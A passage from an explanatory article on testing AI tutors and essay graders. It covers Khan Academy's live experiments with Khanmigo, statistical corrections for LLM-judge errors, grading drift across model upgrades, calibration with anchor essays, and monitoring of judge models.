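| Final answer given away | 3% | 29% |
| Math errors | 5% | 41% |

One measure can improve while another gets worse. In the experiment that cut back the Math Agent's guidance, the tutor gave away far fewer answers, while cognitive engagement fell by 18 per cent. Udeshi and colleagues think that students who could no longer get the answer kept asking for it, and that the judge labelled their requests passive. If so, the fall partly reflects students' annoyance with a tutor that was right to withhold answers. Khan Academy's blog reports the drop in answers given away but not the drop in engagement. The number of turns is just as hard to interpret, because a longer conversation may be a better discussion or a student repeatedly asking for the answer.

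### Correcting for a judge's mistakes

A judge that misses 41 per cent of math errors can still help to estimate how common they are, provided its own error rates are known. Let *p* be the true share of conversations with an error, FPR the judge's false positive rate and FNR its false negative rate, the share of real errors it misses. The share that the judge flags is then

observed = *p* × (1 − FNR) + (1 − *p*) × FPR,

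and solving for the true share gives

*p* = (observed − FPR) / (1 − FNR − FPR).

Epidemiologists have used this formula since 1978 to correct for imperfect medical tests, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language models. Suppose the math-error judge flags 8 per cent of conversations. The corrected rate is

(0.08 − 0.05) / (1 − 0.41 − 0.05) = 0.03 / 0.54 ≈ 5.6 per cent.

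In 1,000 conversations, about 56 would contain a real error. The judge would catch 33 of them and wrongly flag 47 of the other 944, so more than half of its flags would be false alarms.

Udeshi and colleagues adjust all their judge-based results for false positives and negatives. They cite a related method, prediction-powered inference, but don't give their formula, so this calculation only illustrates the principle.

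The error rates have to describe the same unit as the count. Khan Academy's math judge classifies single messages, but the published measure counts whole conversations, and a longer conversation gives the judge more chances to raise a false alarm. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of judges for AI agents that handle transactions, lists this kind of mismatch as a limitation of its own corrected figures. It also shows that no correction can recover the true rate if the judge flags nothing.

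Measuring the judge's error rates also takes human labels. In one example from Lee and colleagues, a team needs about 200 labelled replies to get a confidence interval less than 10 percentage points wide, even if the judge rates an unlimited number of replies.

A change of model creates a more serious problem, because the judge may be better at spotting one model's mistakes than the other's. Suppose the new model makes errors exactly as often as the old one, but subtler ones, so the judge misses 60 per cent of them instead of 41. It will flag 6.9 per cent of conversations, and a correction based on the judge's old error rates will lower this to 3.6 per cent. The team will wrongly conclude that the new model has cut math errors by about a third.

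Fiedler's *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) reports a real case in which this reversed the result. On a set of biology questions, Google's Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. One judge was much worse at telling Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Its raw ratings put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and a correction that used the same error rates for both models put it 33 points behind. Prediction-powered inference, with separate human labels for each model, put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) gives one reason a judge may treat two models differently. A judge tends to accept a wrong answer if it would have made the same mistake, which especially inflates the scores of weaker models from its own provider or family.

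Udeshi and colleagues list one pair of error rates for each judge rather than separate rates for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. If they used the same rates for both models, their results for math errors and giving away answers depend on those judges being equally accurate on both models' responses. This is probably less of a problem for the engagement judge, since it rates what the students write.

### The results of three model changes

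Khan Academy had earlier moved Khanmigo's math tutoring from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-4o, and DiCerbo reported only that this improved the tutoring. For the later changes, Udeshi and colleagues published every statistically significant effect. Their percentages appear to be relative to the old model's figure, and the margins are 95 per cent confidence intervals.

| Step | Change of model | Significant effects |
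|---|---|---|
| Main tutor in Exercise | GPT-4o to GPT-4.1 | Giving away the answer: −96.66% ± 4.66%<br>Turns per conversation: +9.93% ± 2.11% |
| Math Agent in Exercise | GPT-4o to GPT-4.1 | Next-item correctness: +3.41% ± 3.41%<br>Cognitive engagement: +19.29% ± 12.09%<br>Turns per conversation: −3.54% ± 1.80% |
| Request classifier in Tutor Me | GPT-4.1 to GPT-4.1-mini | Cognitive engagement: +11.79% ± 8.52%<br>Median wait for the reply to start: −14.40% ± 1.30%<br>Requests classed as step-by-step math problems: +19.10% ± 4.90% |

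With GPT-4.1 as the main tutor, Khanmigo almost stopped giving away final answers. CS50's tutor had started giving out code more readily after moving to a newer OpenAI model, so a team can't assume that upgrades always change a tutor's behavior in the same direction. Udeshi and colleagues don't explain why Khanmigo gave away fewer answers. One plausible reason is that GPT-4.1 follows instructions more literally, and a ban on giving the final answer leaves little to interpret.

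The estimated fall of 96.66 per cent is not precise to two decimal places. Its confidence interval extends above 100 per cent, which is impossible for a fall but can happen when a corrected rate is close to zero. At that level nearly all the judge's flags are false alarms, so the estimate depends heavily on the judge's false positive rate. Suppose GPT-4o gave away the answer in 15 per cent of conversations, as Weatherholtz and colleagues found for longer ones. A fall of 96.66 per cent would bring GPT-4.1's rate to 0.5 per cent, and a judge that wrongly flagged 3 per cent of clean conversations would flag about 3.3 per cent overall. If the judge wrongly flagged only 2 per cent of clean conversations, the same 3.3 per cent would mean a true rate of about 1.9 per cent and a fall of 87 per cent, which would still be a very large improvement.

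After this change, the tutor gave away far fewer answers, but students did not do significantly better on the next question (next-item correctness), at least within the one or two weeks that Khan Academy's experiments usually last.

Changing the Math Agent's model affected students more, although they never talk to the agent directly. If 22 per cent of conversations were active or constructive beforehand, as in the six school districts, a 19 per cent rise would bring the share to about 27 per cent. The gain in next-item correctness is borderline significant, because its interval reaches down to zero. Khan Academy ran more than 40 experiments in the five months before the paper (roughly 20 "substantive" tests in six months, according to its blog). In 40 experiments, chance alone would produce about two significant changes in next-item correctness, one of them upward. Khan Academy would need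 to repeat this test to be confident of the gain.

The classifier sorts Tutor Me requests into step-by-step math problems, other math and science, essays and the humanities. For step-by-step problems, another OpenAI model, o3-mini, prepares a solution and hints for the tutor. As the classifier, GPT-4.1-mini put 19 per cent more requests in this group, and students solved as large a share of them as before. Changing the smaller model in this early step therefore made o3-mini prepare help more often. Someone investigating a change in the tutor's replies would have missed this cause if they had checked only the main model.

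### "Do no harm"

Khan Academy tested its main tutor's switch from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1 as a "do no harm" change, so it would launch the new model if it matched the old one. According to its blog, it usually launches a change only when GrowthBook estimates a greater than 95 per cent chance of improvement and no guardrail measure has got worse. A lower standard makes sense for model upgrades, since the old model will be retired anyway.

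It is hard to establish that results "matched", however, because an experiment can find no difference simply by being too small to detect one. In a test of whether Khanmigo should see a student's recent attempts, Khan Academy used 608,000 conversations and measured next-item correctness to within 3.79 per cent either way. With that margin, a model that made students 2 per cent less likely to get the next question right could easily pass. Medical researchers handle this with a *non-inferiority trial*, in which they decide beforehand how large a loss they would accept and then require the confidence interval to exclude anything worse. Udeshi and colleagues don't mention such a limit.

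Khan Academy first compares models without changing the prompts, which it acknowledges favours the old model because staff tuned the prompts to it. If the new model still performs better, as GPT-4.1 did, the result is fairly reliable. If it performs worse, it may only need a different prompt, so Khan Academy runs follow-up experiments with tailored prompts where necessary. Stirrup doesn't say whether anyone rewrote the prompts for GPT-5 before Khan Academy rejected it.

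OpenAI will retire GPT-4.1 in January 2027, so keeping it will no longer be an option. In *Update Khanmigo's AI Model*, a post on Khan Academy's support site, a user wrote that Khanmigo gives GPT-4.1 as its model. Chatbots are often wrong about which model they use, but if Khanmigo does still use GPT-4.1, Khan Academy has until the retirement date to compare possible replacements with it. Khan Academy has also looked beyond OpenAI's models. GrowthBook's *What I Learned from Khan Academy About A/B Testing AI* mentions head-to-head tests of OpenAI and Gemini models, and Khan Academy's *New AI Tools Bring Interactive Diagrams and Targeted Practice* announced that Gemini would generate diagrams in Khanmigo from the 2026 school year.

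### Why the offline tests are only smoke tests

Khan Academy used to improve Khanmigo by trying to raise its scores on offline evaluations. It now treats offline evaluations as *smoke tests*, quick checks that a change is fit for students to see, and relies on live experiments to find out whether the change helps.

One of Khan Academy's offline sets contains 63 conversations in which Khanmigo gave away the final answer when a good tutor should have withheld it. To build it, staff took a random sample of real replies, had an LLM judge pick out those that gave away the answer, and kept the ones where a human expert agreed.

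With so few cases, a score of 80 per cent has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way. Udeshi and colleagues found that scores on many of their sets quickly rose above 80 per cent, after which those sets could no longer measure improvement.

Staff chose only cases that an earlier version of Khanmigo had failed. Because replies vary, that version would probably pass some of the 63 on a second attempt, so developers have to run the old model again instead of assuming that it would fail them all. The set also contains no situations in which only the new model goes wrong, so it tends to favour the new model, although the unchanged prompts favour the old one.

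Both of Khan Academy's main measures depend on what students do next, but its offline tests each cover only a single reply. Staff also have to remove personal information from the test sets and update them as students' behaviour changes.

In another Khan Academy study, offline testing overstated how well a change worked. Burleigh, Han and DiCerbo (2025) had a model criticise its own output to stop it giving inappropriate hints during conversation-based assessments. This reduced such hints by 90.7 per cent in synthetic conversations, but by between 24 and 75 per cent in data from a real high-school math pilot.

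The other set, which contains 794 real Tutor Me requests, is more informative because each request has a correct category and can be sorted without a conversation. The classifier scored higher on this set than the team had expected, which encouraged them to try the smaller GPT-4.1-mini. They still ran a live experiment before adopting it.

### Students find the new tutor's weak points

Some students try to get Khanmigo to give them the answer. Udeshi and colleagues report that whenever a change makes this harder, students quickly find new ways to do it. The rate of given-away answers rises and falls, and Khan Academy eventually loses some, but not all, of the gain.

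Because of this, the published improvements can't simply be combined. Telling the tutor how well a student had mastered the skill reduced how often it gave away answers by 55 per cent, and the other two changes reduced it by 85.5 and 96.66 per cent. If all three reductions had lasted in full and built on one another, the rate would now be about 0.2 per cent of its original level, but the seesaw suggests that it is higher.

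A short experiment probably misses most of this adaptation. While it runs, a student may get the old model in one conversation and the new one in the next, so a trick that works in one may fail in the other. After the launch, every conversation has the same weak points, and classmates can share them. The experiment therefore likely measures a larger fall than the one that lasts.

To tell a change in students' behavior from a change in the model, the team can rerun its saved offline conversations through the tutor. If the tutor still withholds the answers, the students have probably changed their approach.

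Khan Academy's main measures improved over Thanksgiving and Christmas. Teachers no longer required anyone to practise then, and Udeshi and colleagues believe that the students who kept practising were the more motivated ones. A before-and-after comparison would therefore make a new model launched in mid-December look better than its predecessor, even if it taught no better.

### What live experiments cost

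Khan Academy usually randomises by conversation, which it calls a thread, instead of by student. A student who has ten conversations is randomly assigned ten times, so an experiment gathers data faster. For large changes to the interface, Khan Academy keeps each student on one version throughout.

Randomising by thread means that the same student may get a tutor that readily shows worked examples on Monday and one that rarely does on Tuesday. It can also make the models look more alike than they are, because anything useful a student learns from the new model carries over into later conversations with the old one. This kind of experiment also can't show how a whole term with one model affects a student, because no student in it spends a term with only one.

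The test subjects are mostly schoolchildren, and some of them get a worse tutor. When Khan Academy tried removing the Math Agent, students in those conversations saw twice as many math errors. The usual defence, and the reason Hill called experiments "a safety net", is that every student would have got the worse version without an experiment. This is convincing for changes that Khan Academy would otherwise have launched for everyone, or that a provider's deadline forces on it, but less convincing for speculative ideas. Udeshi and colleagues don't discuss consent.

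Even a well-run experiment covers only the conversations students choose to have. Oreopoulos and Low randomly assigned grades in 18 Tennessee middle schools to use Khan Academy with Khanmigo in remedial math sessions, and followed them for two years. Math scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, about what earlier research had found for Khan Academy without AI. In the second year, the median student messaged Khanmigo in only 17 per cent of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake, and a better model can do little for the rest. In January 2026, while the trial was running, Khan Academy also made Khanmigo open automatically during exercises. The tutor is likely to change during any trial long enough to measure lasting learning.

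Most educational tools couldn't copy Khan Academy's method because they have too few users. The individual tests described on its blog used between 352,000 and 1.36 million conversations, and the smallest took five days. Margins of error shrink with the square root of the sample, so a tool with a hundredth of the traffic has margins ten times as wide. With about 6,000 conversations, Khan Academy's margin of 3.79 per cent on next-item correctness would have been about 38 per cent, too wide to detect any improvement it has reported. A small tool's developers could still detect a change as large as the one Khan Academy saw when its tutor almost stopped giving away answers. They could find out whether a new model had started doing students' work for them, but probably not whether students were learning slightly less.

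## How essay scores shift when the grading model is upgraded

An essay grader is easier than a tutor to test before an upgrade. A tutor's reply affects what the student types next, which is why Khan Academy compares models on live conversations. An essay doesn't change when a different model scores it, so even a small company can run last term's essays through the old and new models and compare the marks.

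In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) tested five model upgrades in August 2026 by scoring the same essays with the old and new models. All five upgrades changed the average score, in one case by 133 points out of 1,000. Sunkavalli pre-registered the hypotheses and the rules for deciding them before collecting any scores.

### Why correlation hides a harsh grader

The 2,377 essays came from two public collections. The first had 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam. ENEM marks five competencies from 0 to 200 in steps of 40, for a total out of 1,000. The other 1,400 were English essays from a 2012 competition in automated scoring, each marked by two trained human raters. Twelve models from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Qwen scored the essays three times each through Amazon's hosting service, Bedrock. One model scored only the Portuguese essays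 because its provider cut off access partway through. The project cost about $460 in model fees.

On the Portuguese essays, Meta's Llama 3.3 gave scores that averaged 30 points above the human markers' scores for the same essays, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 189 points below them. The two models therefore differed in severity by 219 points, or 44 points on each competency, which is more than a full step of the marking scale.

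Trained human raters differ much less than the models do. The two who scored the English essays differed on average by no more than about 1 per cent of the score range, while the eleven models' scores were spread over 15 to 33 per cent of it. The gap between the highest and lowest scores tends to be wider with eleven graders than with two, but after Sunkavalli adjusted for this, the models' spread was still 8 to 15 times that of the human raters.

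Developers usually choose a grading model by its correlation with human scores, but correlation doesn't measure how severely a model grades. It measures whether two graders put essays in a similar order with similar spacing, so it stays the same if one grader takes the same number of points off every essay. Suppose human markers give three essays 500, 600 and 700. One model gives them 510, 610 and 710, and another gives them 330, 430 and 530. Both models' scores correlate perfectly with the human scores, but with a pass mark of 600, the first model passes two students and the second passes none.

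All twelve models' scores in the audit correlated with the human scores at between 0.47 and 0.56, so a developer comparing the models on this measure would have seen little difference between Llama 3.3 and Sonnet 4.6.

The low correlations are partly due to the human scores. The Portuguese marks came from websites where students submit practice essays, and nobody recorded who marked what. On the English essays, the best models' scores correlated with one trained rater's at 0.51 to 0.69, depending on the essay task, while the second trained rater's correlated at 0.62 to 0.77. Errors in the human marks would change how severe each model looks, but not the shift between two model versions that scored the same essays.

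### Five upgrades

| Change of model | Shift in average score (0–1000) | Correlation with human scores | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 | 0.51 to 0.51 | 0.32 to 0.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 | 0.51 to 0.53 | 0.36 to 0.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 | 0.55 to 0.56 | 0.36 to 0.35 |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 | 0.47 to 0.50 | 0.18 to 0.33 |
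| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | 0.50 to 0.53 | 0.38 to 0.38 |

A plus sign means the newer model was more lenient. To see how large a shift chance alone could produce, Sunkavalli repeatedly reversed the signs of the score differences at random and noted the largest resulting average. All five real shifts were beyond the 99 per cent limit. Random sampling by the models doesn't explain the shifts either, since changing the temperature from 0.7 to 0 moved each model's average by no more than 9 points.

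The upgrade from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 would have passed a correlation check, because the correlation rose slightly, but it would have been a serious regression for students. If a student submitted a draft before the upgrade and a revision worth 60 points more afterwards, their score would fall by 73 points on average.

The direction of a shift was also unpredictable. Sonnet became more lenient with one upgrade and much harsher with the next, so a team could not have used the earlier trend to prepare for Sonnet 4.6. Some upgrades brought scores closer to the human ones. Nova Lite's scores were 148 points below the human scores and its successor's were only 23 below, but the change still breaks any comparison with marks from the previous term.

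Agreement with human scores changed detectably in four of the five upgrades. This refuted Sunkavalli's expectation of "silent drift", in which severity changes while agreement stays the same. Agreement was measured by quadratically weighted kappa, which is 1 for identical scores and 0 for chance agreement, and penalises each disagreement by the square of its size. Kappa therefore falls when a model's marks as a whole move away from the human ones. It rose when the new model was closer to the human average and fell when it was further away.

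Kappa is a poor way to detect changes in grading severity. Llama 3.3 scored essays an average of 30 points above the human graders, and Llama 4 scored them 40 points below. The two gaps were similar in size, and kappa stayed at 0.38 after the upgrade even though students lost an average of 71 points. Developers can detect such a shift by comparing the two models' average scores directly.

The exact figures probably won't carry over to other tools. Sunkavalli used only one hosting platform, and an upgrade there may have changed the serving software along with the model. Rephrasing the marking instructions also changed the models' order from harshest to most lenient, considerably in English but only slightly in Portuguese. The models had to answer in at most 100 tokens, which left little room to reason about an essay before scoring it, and scores might shift differently in a tool that allows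 such reasoning.

### How testing organisations keep scores comparable

Testing organisations dealt with changing graders long before language models existed. ETS, the American organisation that runs the GRE exam for graduate admissions, expects its scores to mean the same thing over time and across different versions of a test. One method is *equating*, which adjusts scores on one version of a test so that each score represents the same level of performance as it does on another version. If equally able students average 5 points less on the June paper than on the March paper, the simplest form of equating adds 5 points to every June score.

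Upgrading a tool's grading model changes the marker but not the essays or the marking scheme. The usual check after a change of markers is *trend scoring*, in which the new markers re-score a sample of old answers. Donoghue and Sgammato (2025), in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*, point out that the same issues arise when an organisation replaces an automated scoring engine with a revised version.

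They also warn that an ordinary paired t-test can detect drift where none exists if the old answers were picked by their original score, as organisations often do, for instance to get equal numbers at each mark. The test checks whether the average difference between old and new scores is larger than chance would produce. In their simplest example, an answer can score 1 or 2, and re-scoring gives each mark equally often whatever the answer got before. If 90 of the 100 chosen answers originally scored 2, the average falls from 1.9 to 1.5 and the new markers look strict. If 80 originally scored 1, it rises from 1.2 to 1.5 and the same markers look lenient.

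A less extreme version of this happens whenever scores contain some luck. If a developer builds a test set from essays that the old model marked unusually high, the new model will probably mark them lower. Drawing the essays at random avoids the problem. When the sample has to be chosen by old score, Donoghue and Sgammato compare the new marks with a second set of marks from the original occasion, separately for each original score. To do this with a language model, the developer needs to have the old model score the essays twice while that model is still available.

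Earlier scoring engines measured features that developers designed by hand, work that Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2025) of ETS say generative AI reduces. Those engines were easier to manage, partly because their owners decided when to change them. *The Role of Robust Software in Automated Scoring* describes two policies for updates. An organisation can release each improvement as soon as staff have reviewed it, or update the engine rarely, on a schedule that everyone affected has agreed well in advance. A company that rents its grading model can follow the second policy only while the provider keeps the old model running.

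In *Using Automated Scoring as a Trend Score*, Trapani, Bridgeman and Breyer (2014) evaluated whether ETS could use its scoring engine, e-rater, as a fixed reference to keep the GRE's writing scale stable. An unchanged engine suits this purpose because it applies the same rules every year, while human markers' standards can drift. ETS also examined e-rater's own stability. In one phase of their GRE study, *A Study of the Use of the e-rater Scoring Engine*, Breyer, Attali and colleagues (2014) introduced a bias to simulate training the engine on a less able group of students.

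Human marking is also a continuing check on some engines. According to a description of its state tests from 2024, the Texas Education Agency sends at least a quarter of the written answers its engine scores to human scorers and uses their marks to monitor the engine throughout the scoring period.

A well-run testing programme can keep drift very small. Measurement Incorporated's *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* reports that changes in marking over several administrations altered students' final scores by less than one point, on scales 432 to 582 points long. That is at most about 0.2 per cent of the scale, while the Sonnet upgrade moved essay scores by 13 per cent. The comparison is rough because a final test score presumably combines several answers, so a change in how one answer is marked has less effect on it.

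### Calibrating the new model

A developer can apply a simple form of equating to a new grading model by using an anchor set of human-scored essays. The model scores these essays, and the developer adds the average difference between the human marks and the model's marks to every later score.

If human markers scored three anchor essays 400, 600 and 800, and the new model gives them 340, 460 and 580, the model is 140 points too low on average. Adding 140 to each score corrects the average but gives 480, 600 and 720. The weakest essay is now 80 points too high and the strongest 80 points too low, because the model uses a narrower range of marks than the humans. *Linear equating* adjusts the spread as well as the average, and in this simplified example it would recover all three human marks.

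Sunkavalli tried both methods on the audit's Portuguese essays. These tests were exploratory because they came after registration and reused existing scores. One simulated a school that scores one group of essays with Sonnet 4.5 and an equally good group with Sonnet 4.6. Without calibration, the second group appeared 133 points worse. When Sunkavalli calibrated each version on 100 human-scored essays, this false decline shrank to 0.1 points on average. The error for a single school would be a little larger because its 100 essays are a random sample, but it would be within 13 points for 95 per cent of schools.

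Calibration works well for comparing groups but improves individual scores much less. Across the models, the typical error on a single essay (the root-mean-square difference from the human score) was 191 points before calibration. Adding the average difference from 10 anchor essays cut it to 167, and using 100 anchors cut it to 160. Linear equating with 100 anchors cut it to 154. Sunkavalli's figures imply that the human scores had a standard deviation of about 180 points, so giving every essay the average human score would produce a typical error of about 180. The calibrated models were only moderately better than this, though some of their remaining error comes from the human scores.

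The errors matter most near a pass mark. Sunkavalli set a pass mark of 600 and looked at Nova Lite, the harshest of the cheaper models. Before calibration, 56 per cent of all essays passed on the human score but failed on the model's, and 1 per cent did the reverse. After calibration with 100 anchors, 10 per cent wrongly failed and 16 per cent wrongly passed. The model still put 26 per cent of essays on the wrong side of the pass mark, or about eight students in a class of 30. Sunkavalli concluded that none of the models was fit to make pass or fail decisions unaided.

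No fixed adjustment can remove this kind of error, because the model ranks the essays differently than the human graders do. Scoring each essay several times and averaging the results doesn't help much. The average is more stable than a single score, but it converges on the score the model tends to give rather than the one human graders would give.

How severely a model grades can also depend on how good the essay is. On the Portuguese essays, the models on average gave the weakest fifth 62 points more than the humans did and the strongest fifth 216 points fewer. Part of this difference is the effect that Donoghue and Sgammato warn about, since an essay with a very high human score probably had some luck. Sunkavalli therefore repeated the test on the English essays, using one human rater to sort the essays and the other to judge the models. The pattern held on two of the four essay tasks,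 disappeared on one and reversed on the fourth. Where it holds, adding the same number of points to every score will leave strong writers with marks that are too low.

The anchors also have to match the real assignment. When Sunkavalli asked the models for one overall score instead of five separate ones, their severity on the same essays shifted by up to 0.79 standard deviations. A developer who calibrated a grader on last year's rubric may need to recalibrate it when the rubric changes, even if the model stays the same.

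### How many essays a drift check needs

A developer who only wants to know whether an upgrade made grading harsher or more lenient can score the same essays with both versions and look at the difference for each essay. This removes the effect of differences in quality between essays, which would otherwise hide a small shift, and it doesn't require human scores.

Let SD be the standard deviation of those differences and *n* the number of essays. The average difference then has a standard error of SD/√*n*. At the usual 5 per cent significance level, the observed average has to be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For it to get that far 80 per cent of the time, the true shift must be another 0.84 standard errors beyond that point, or 2.8 in total:

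shift = 2.8 × SD / √*n*, so *n* ≈ (2.8 × SD / shift)².

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, use the same factor of 2.8 to report the smallest effects that their experiments could detect.

In Sunkavalli's five comparisons, SD ranged from 47 to 104 points. Even at the largest SD, the formula gives only five essays as the number needed to detect a shift of 133 points, though a few more would be prudent because the approximation is slightly optimistic for tiny samples. With 20 essays, the smallest shift that a check would detect 80 per cent of the time is between 29 and 65 points, depending on SD. This fits Sunkavalli's results, in which a 20-essay check detected four of the five upgrades at least 86 per cent of the time but was too small to reliably detect the 19-point shift between the two versions of Opus.

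Sunkavalli found that about 100 essays were needed for that one, which gave a 99 per cent chance of detecting it. An 80 per cent chance takes fewer. If SD was at the bottom of the range, the formula gives

(2.8 × 47 / 19)² ≈ 48 essays.

However, Sunkavalli averaged three scores for each essay from each version, which removes much of the random variation. Repeated scores of the same essay had a standard deviation of about 43 points on average across the models. For a developer who scores each essay only once with each version, SD would rise to

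√(47² + 2 × (1 − 1/3) × 43²) ≈ 68,

and the number of essays to

(2.8 × 68 / 19)² ≈ 100.

Some models vary less between attempts than this average and would need fewer essays. Still, 100 essays is a reasonable number for detecting shifts of around 20 points, and the check costs very little to run. Detecting a shift half as large takes four times as many essays, so a team should first decide what size of change would matter to its students.

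The developer has to collect the old model's scores before the provider shuts that model down, and should score every essay in a fresh session. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Impacts of Histories and Models on LLM Grading*, had xAI's Grok mark 50 reading reports from a postgraduate software engineering course, either separately or one after another in a continuing chat. The grades differed significantly between the two methods. If the real tool scores essays separately but the developer scores the anchor essays in one long chat, the developer could mistake this difference for an effect of the upgrade.

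Zhou and colleagues also compared Grok with gpt-oss-120b on 180 reports, using the same instructions. The two models ranked the reports quite differently. More worryingly, gpt-oss-120b's scores were not very consistent when it marked the same reports again. This model became the default at Aachen when GPT-4o was no longer available, so a lecturer who used it for grading there would have needed to check its consistency as well as its severity.

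### Upgrades that change which work comes out on top

Comparing average marks can miss a large change in individual marks. Zhang and Yang showed this in October 2026 with three pairs of open-weight models that scored short proposals for machine-learning research. They ran their own fixed copies of the models, so their results can't come from an unannounced change by a provider, which remains possible in Sunkavalli's audit.

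They also looked at how much the selection would change after an upgrade if a research group used the model to pick the best 30 per cent of the proposals.

| Upgrade | Change in average score | Share of the top 30% that changed | Part added by the new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 SD more lenient | 37% | 12 points |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 SD stricter, within chance | 39% | 35 points |
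| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 SD more lenient | 59% | 14 points |

The last column accounts for selections that change even when the same version scores everything a second time. Mistral's 59 per cent is the most striking figure, but its old version was so inconsistent that much of this change would probably have happened without an upgrade.

Gemma better shows the risk of checking only averages. The new version graded weak proposals much more strictly and strong ones more leniently, but the two effects nearly cancelled out, so the average barely moved. A drift check like the one described above could well have reported no change.

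Mistral's new version failed in a different way, giving 93 per cent of proposals the same score. With so many ties, which proposals make the top 30 per cent depends largely on how the software orders tied scores. The model still wrote a different, specific explanation for each proposal, so a teacher who read a few comments would have noticed nothing wrong. Rewording the prompt restored some of the spread in scores, and the problem did not appear on a separate set of code reviews.

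Zhang and Yang then tried to convert old scores into new ones with a straight-line formula, much like linear equating. For Qwen, a formula fitted to 40 or more ordinary proposals usually removed about three quarters of the average gap, or slightly more. For Gemma, it usually did not achieve even that. For both models, a formula fitted to the entire pool removed less than 8 per cent of the variation in score changes between proposals. This limit is unavoidable if the new model has changed the order of the proposals. If two essays both got a 6 from the old model and now get a 5 and a 7, no conversion table can produce both new scores from the same old score.

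They propose checking a new model on about 50 varied examples, which takes roughly 200 calls, and choosing the response by what has changed:

- If more than half of the scores fall on one value, or the model barely separates good work from bad, the team should not use it.
- If the order has changed by more than it does when either version scores the work twice, the team should re-score everything with the new model or keep the old one.
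- If only the average has moved, calibration is enough.

Zhang and Yang set the thresholds after seeing most of their data, so the procedure still needs testing elsewhere. But they applied it unchanged to OpenAI's move from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, and the result was a recommendation to calibrate. The two versions put 33 per cent of proposals on different sides of the cut-off without calibration and 19 per cent with it. For an essay grader, the extra checks require no further scoring once both models have scored the anchors.

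### Telling the new model to be more lenient

A developer whose new grader is too harsh might try to correct it by changing the prompt. Guo (2026), in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, tested something similar in November, using papers submitted to ICLR 2027, a large machine-learning conference. The models rated each paper from 1 to 4, where a 3 or 4 meant the conference should accept it.

Claude Opus 4.6 recommended accepting 62 per cent of 183 randomly chosen papers. Opus 5.5, released seven months later, recommended accepting 10 per cent of the same papers. In a test on 60 papers, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash recommended accepting 68 per cent and Gemini 4 Hydrogen 15 per cent.

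Guo then told the two Opus models that the conference accepts about 30 per cent of submissions and asked them to rate accordingly. On a smaller set of papers, the older version rose to 92 per cent and the newer one stayed at 12, so the gap grew to 79 points. Removing a sentence about not inflating scores left a gap of 74 points, and replacing the software's system prompt left one of 43 points.

The rating scale exaggerates the difference somewhat. The twenty models in the study gave a 2 or a 3 in 473 of 475 reviews of the main set of papers, so a fairly small change in severity can turn an acceptance into a rejection. On another 57 papers, the two Opus versions' acceptance rates differed by 44 percentage points, but their estimates of each paper's rank correlated at 0.73. Two runs of the same version correlated at 0.87 or more, so the upgrade also changed the ranking, though less than it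 changed the verdicts.

Guo also found that the written feedback changed along with the scores. Opus 5.5 listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper, compared with 12 for Opus 4.6, counted after another model had rewritten the critiques in neutral language. An automated check against the papers found support for over 80 per cent of both versions' criticisms, so most of the extra ones were not invented. When Guo removed all ratings from the critiques and had the Opus models score the critiques alone, the acceptance rate was 35 points lower with Opus 5.5's critiques than with Opus 4.6's. Calibration can correct a student's score, but the feedback will still list about twice as many faults as before the upgrade.

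These were research papers, and a prompt with sample essays and their marks might work better than one that states an acceptance rate. Guo advises checking any threshold against human decisions for every new version, and a fixed set of human-scored work is well suited to this.

### Upgrading a tutor and its judge separately

LLM judges that monitor a tutor change in the same ways, and a newer judge isn't reliably better. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) tested models from the Chinese company MiniMax as judges and found no reliable gain in accuracy from one release to the next.

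Suppose a team upgrades its tutor and its judge together. The old judge flagged 10 per cent of the old tutor's replies for giving away the answer, and the new judge flags 15 per cent of the new tutor's. Either upgrade could explain the increase, so the team has the new judge re-score a saved set of the old tutor's replies. If it flags 16 per cent of them, the judge has become stricter and the tutor is probably about as good as before. If it flags 9 per cent, the tutor has probably got worse.

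The team should not upgrade the tutor and the judge at the same time unless it re-scores the old tutor's replies with the new judge. Replacing the judge first, while the old tutor is still running, is simplest because the same judge can then rate both tutors. The team also needs to check the new judge against human labels on both tutors' replies.

Retirement dates can make this hard to arrange. A team that still used GPT-4.1 for its tutor and a GPT-4o snapshot for its judge, as in Khan Academy's published work, would have to replace both by January 2027.

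*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes monitoring the judge continuously by mixing a fixed set of human-labelled examples into its normal work. The tutor can't affect the scores of those examples, so if the scores change, the judge has changed. Li tested this on simulated streams of 1,200 chatbot replies in which the judge switched partway through from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, a slightly more lenient model. The method detected the switch in all 60 runs when it used 200 labelled examples and re-scored one after every five replies, but in only four when it used 50 examples and re-scored one after every 20 replies.

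Too few examples can also lead a team to blame the product when only the judge has changed. When Li simulated a much harsher judge and used the smaller set, the system wrongly reported in 48 of 60 runs that the product had got worse. Conversely, a more lenient judge can hide a real decline in the tutor.

Checking more often is only a partial solution because false alarms add up. Li found that the common method of repeating an ordinary significance test after every new score raised a false alarm in 75 per cent of streams where nothing had changed. Li's method accumulates evidence in a way that keeps the total risk of a false alarm below a chosen limit, however often the team checks.

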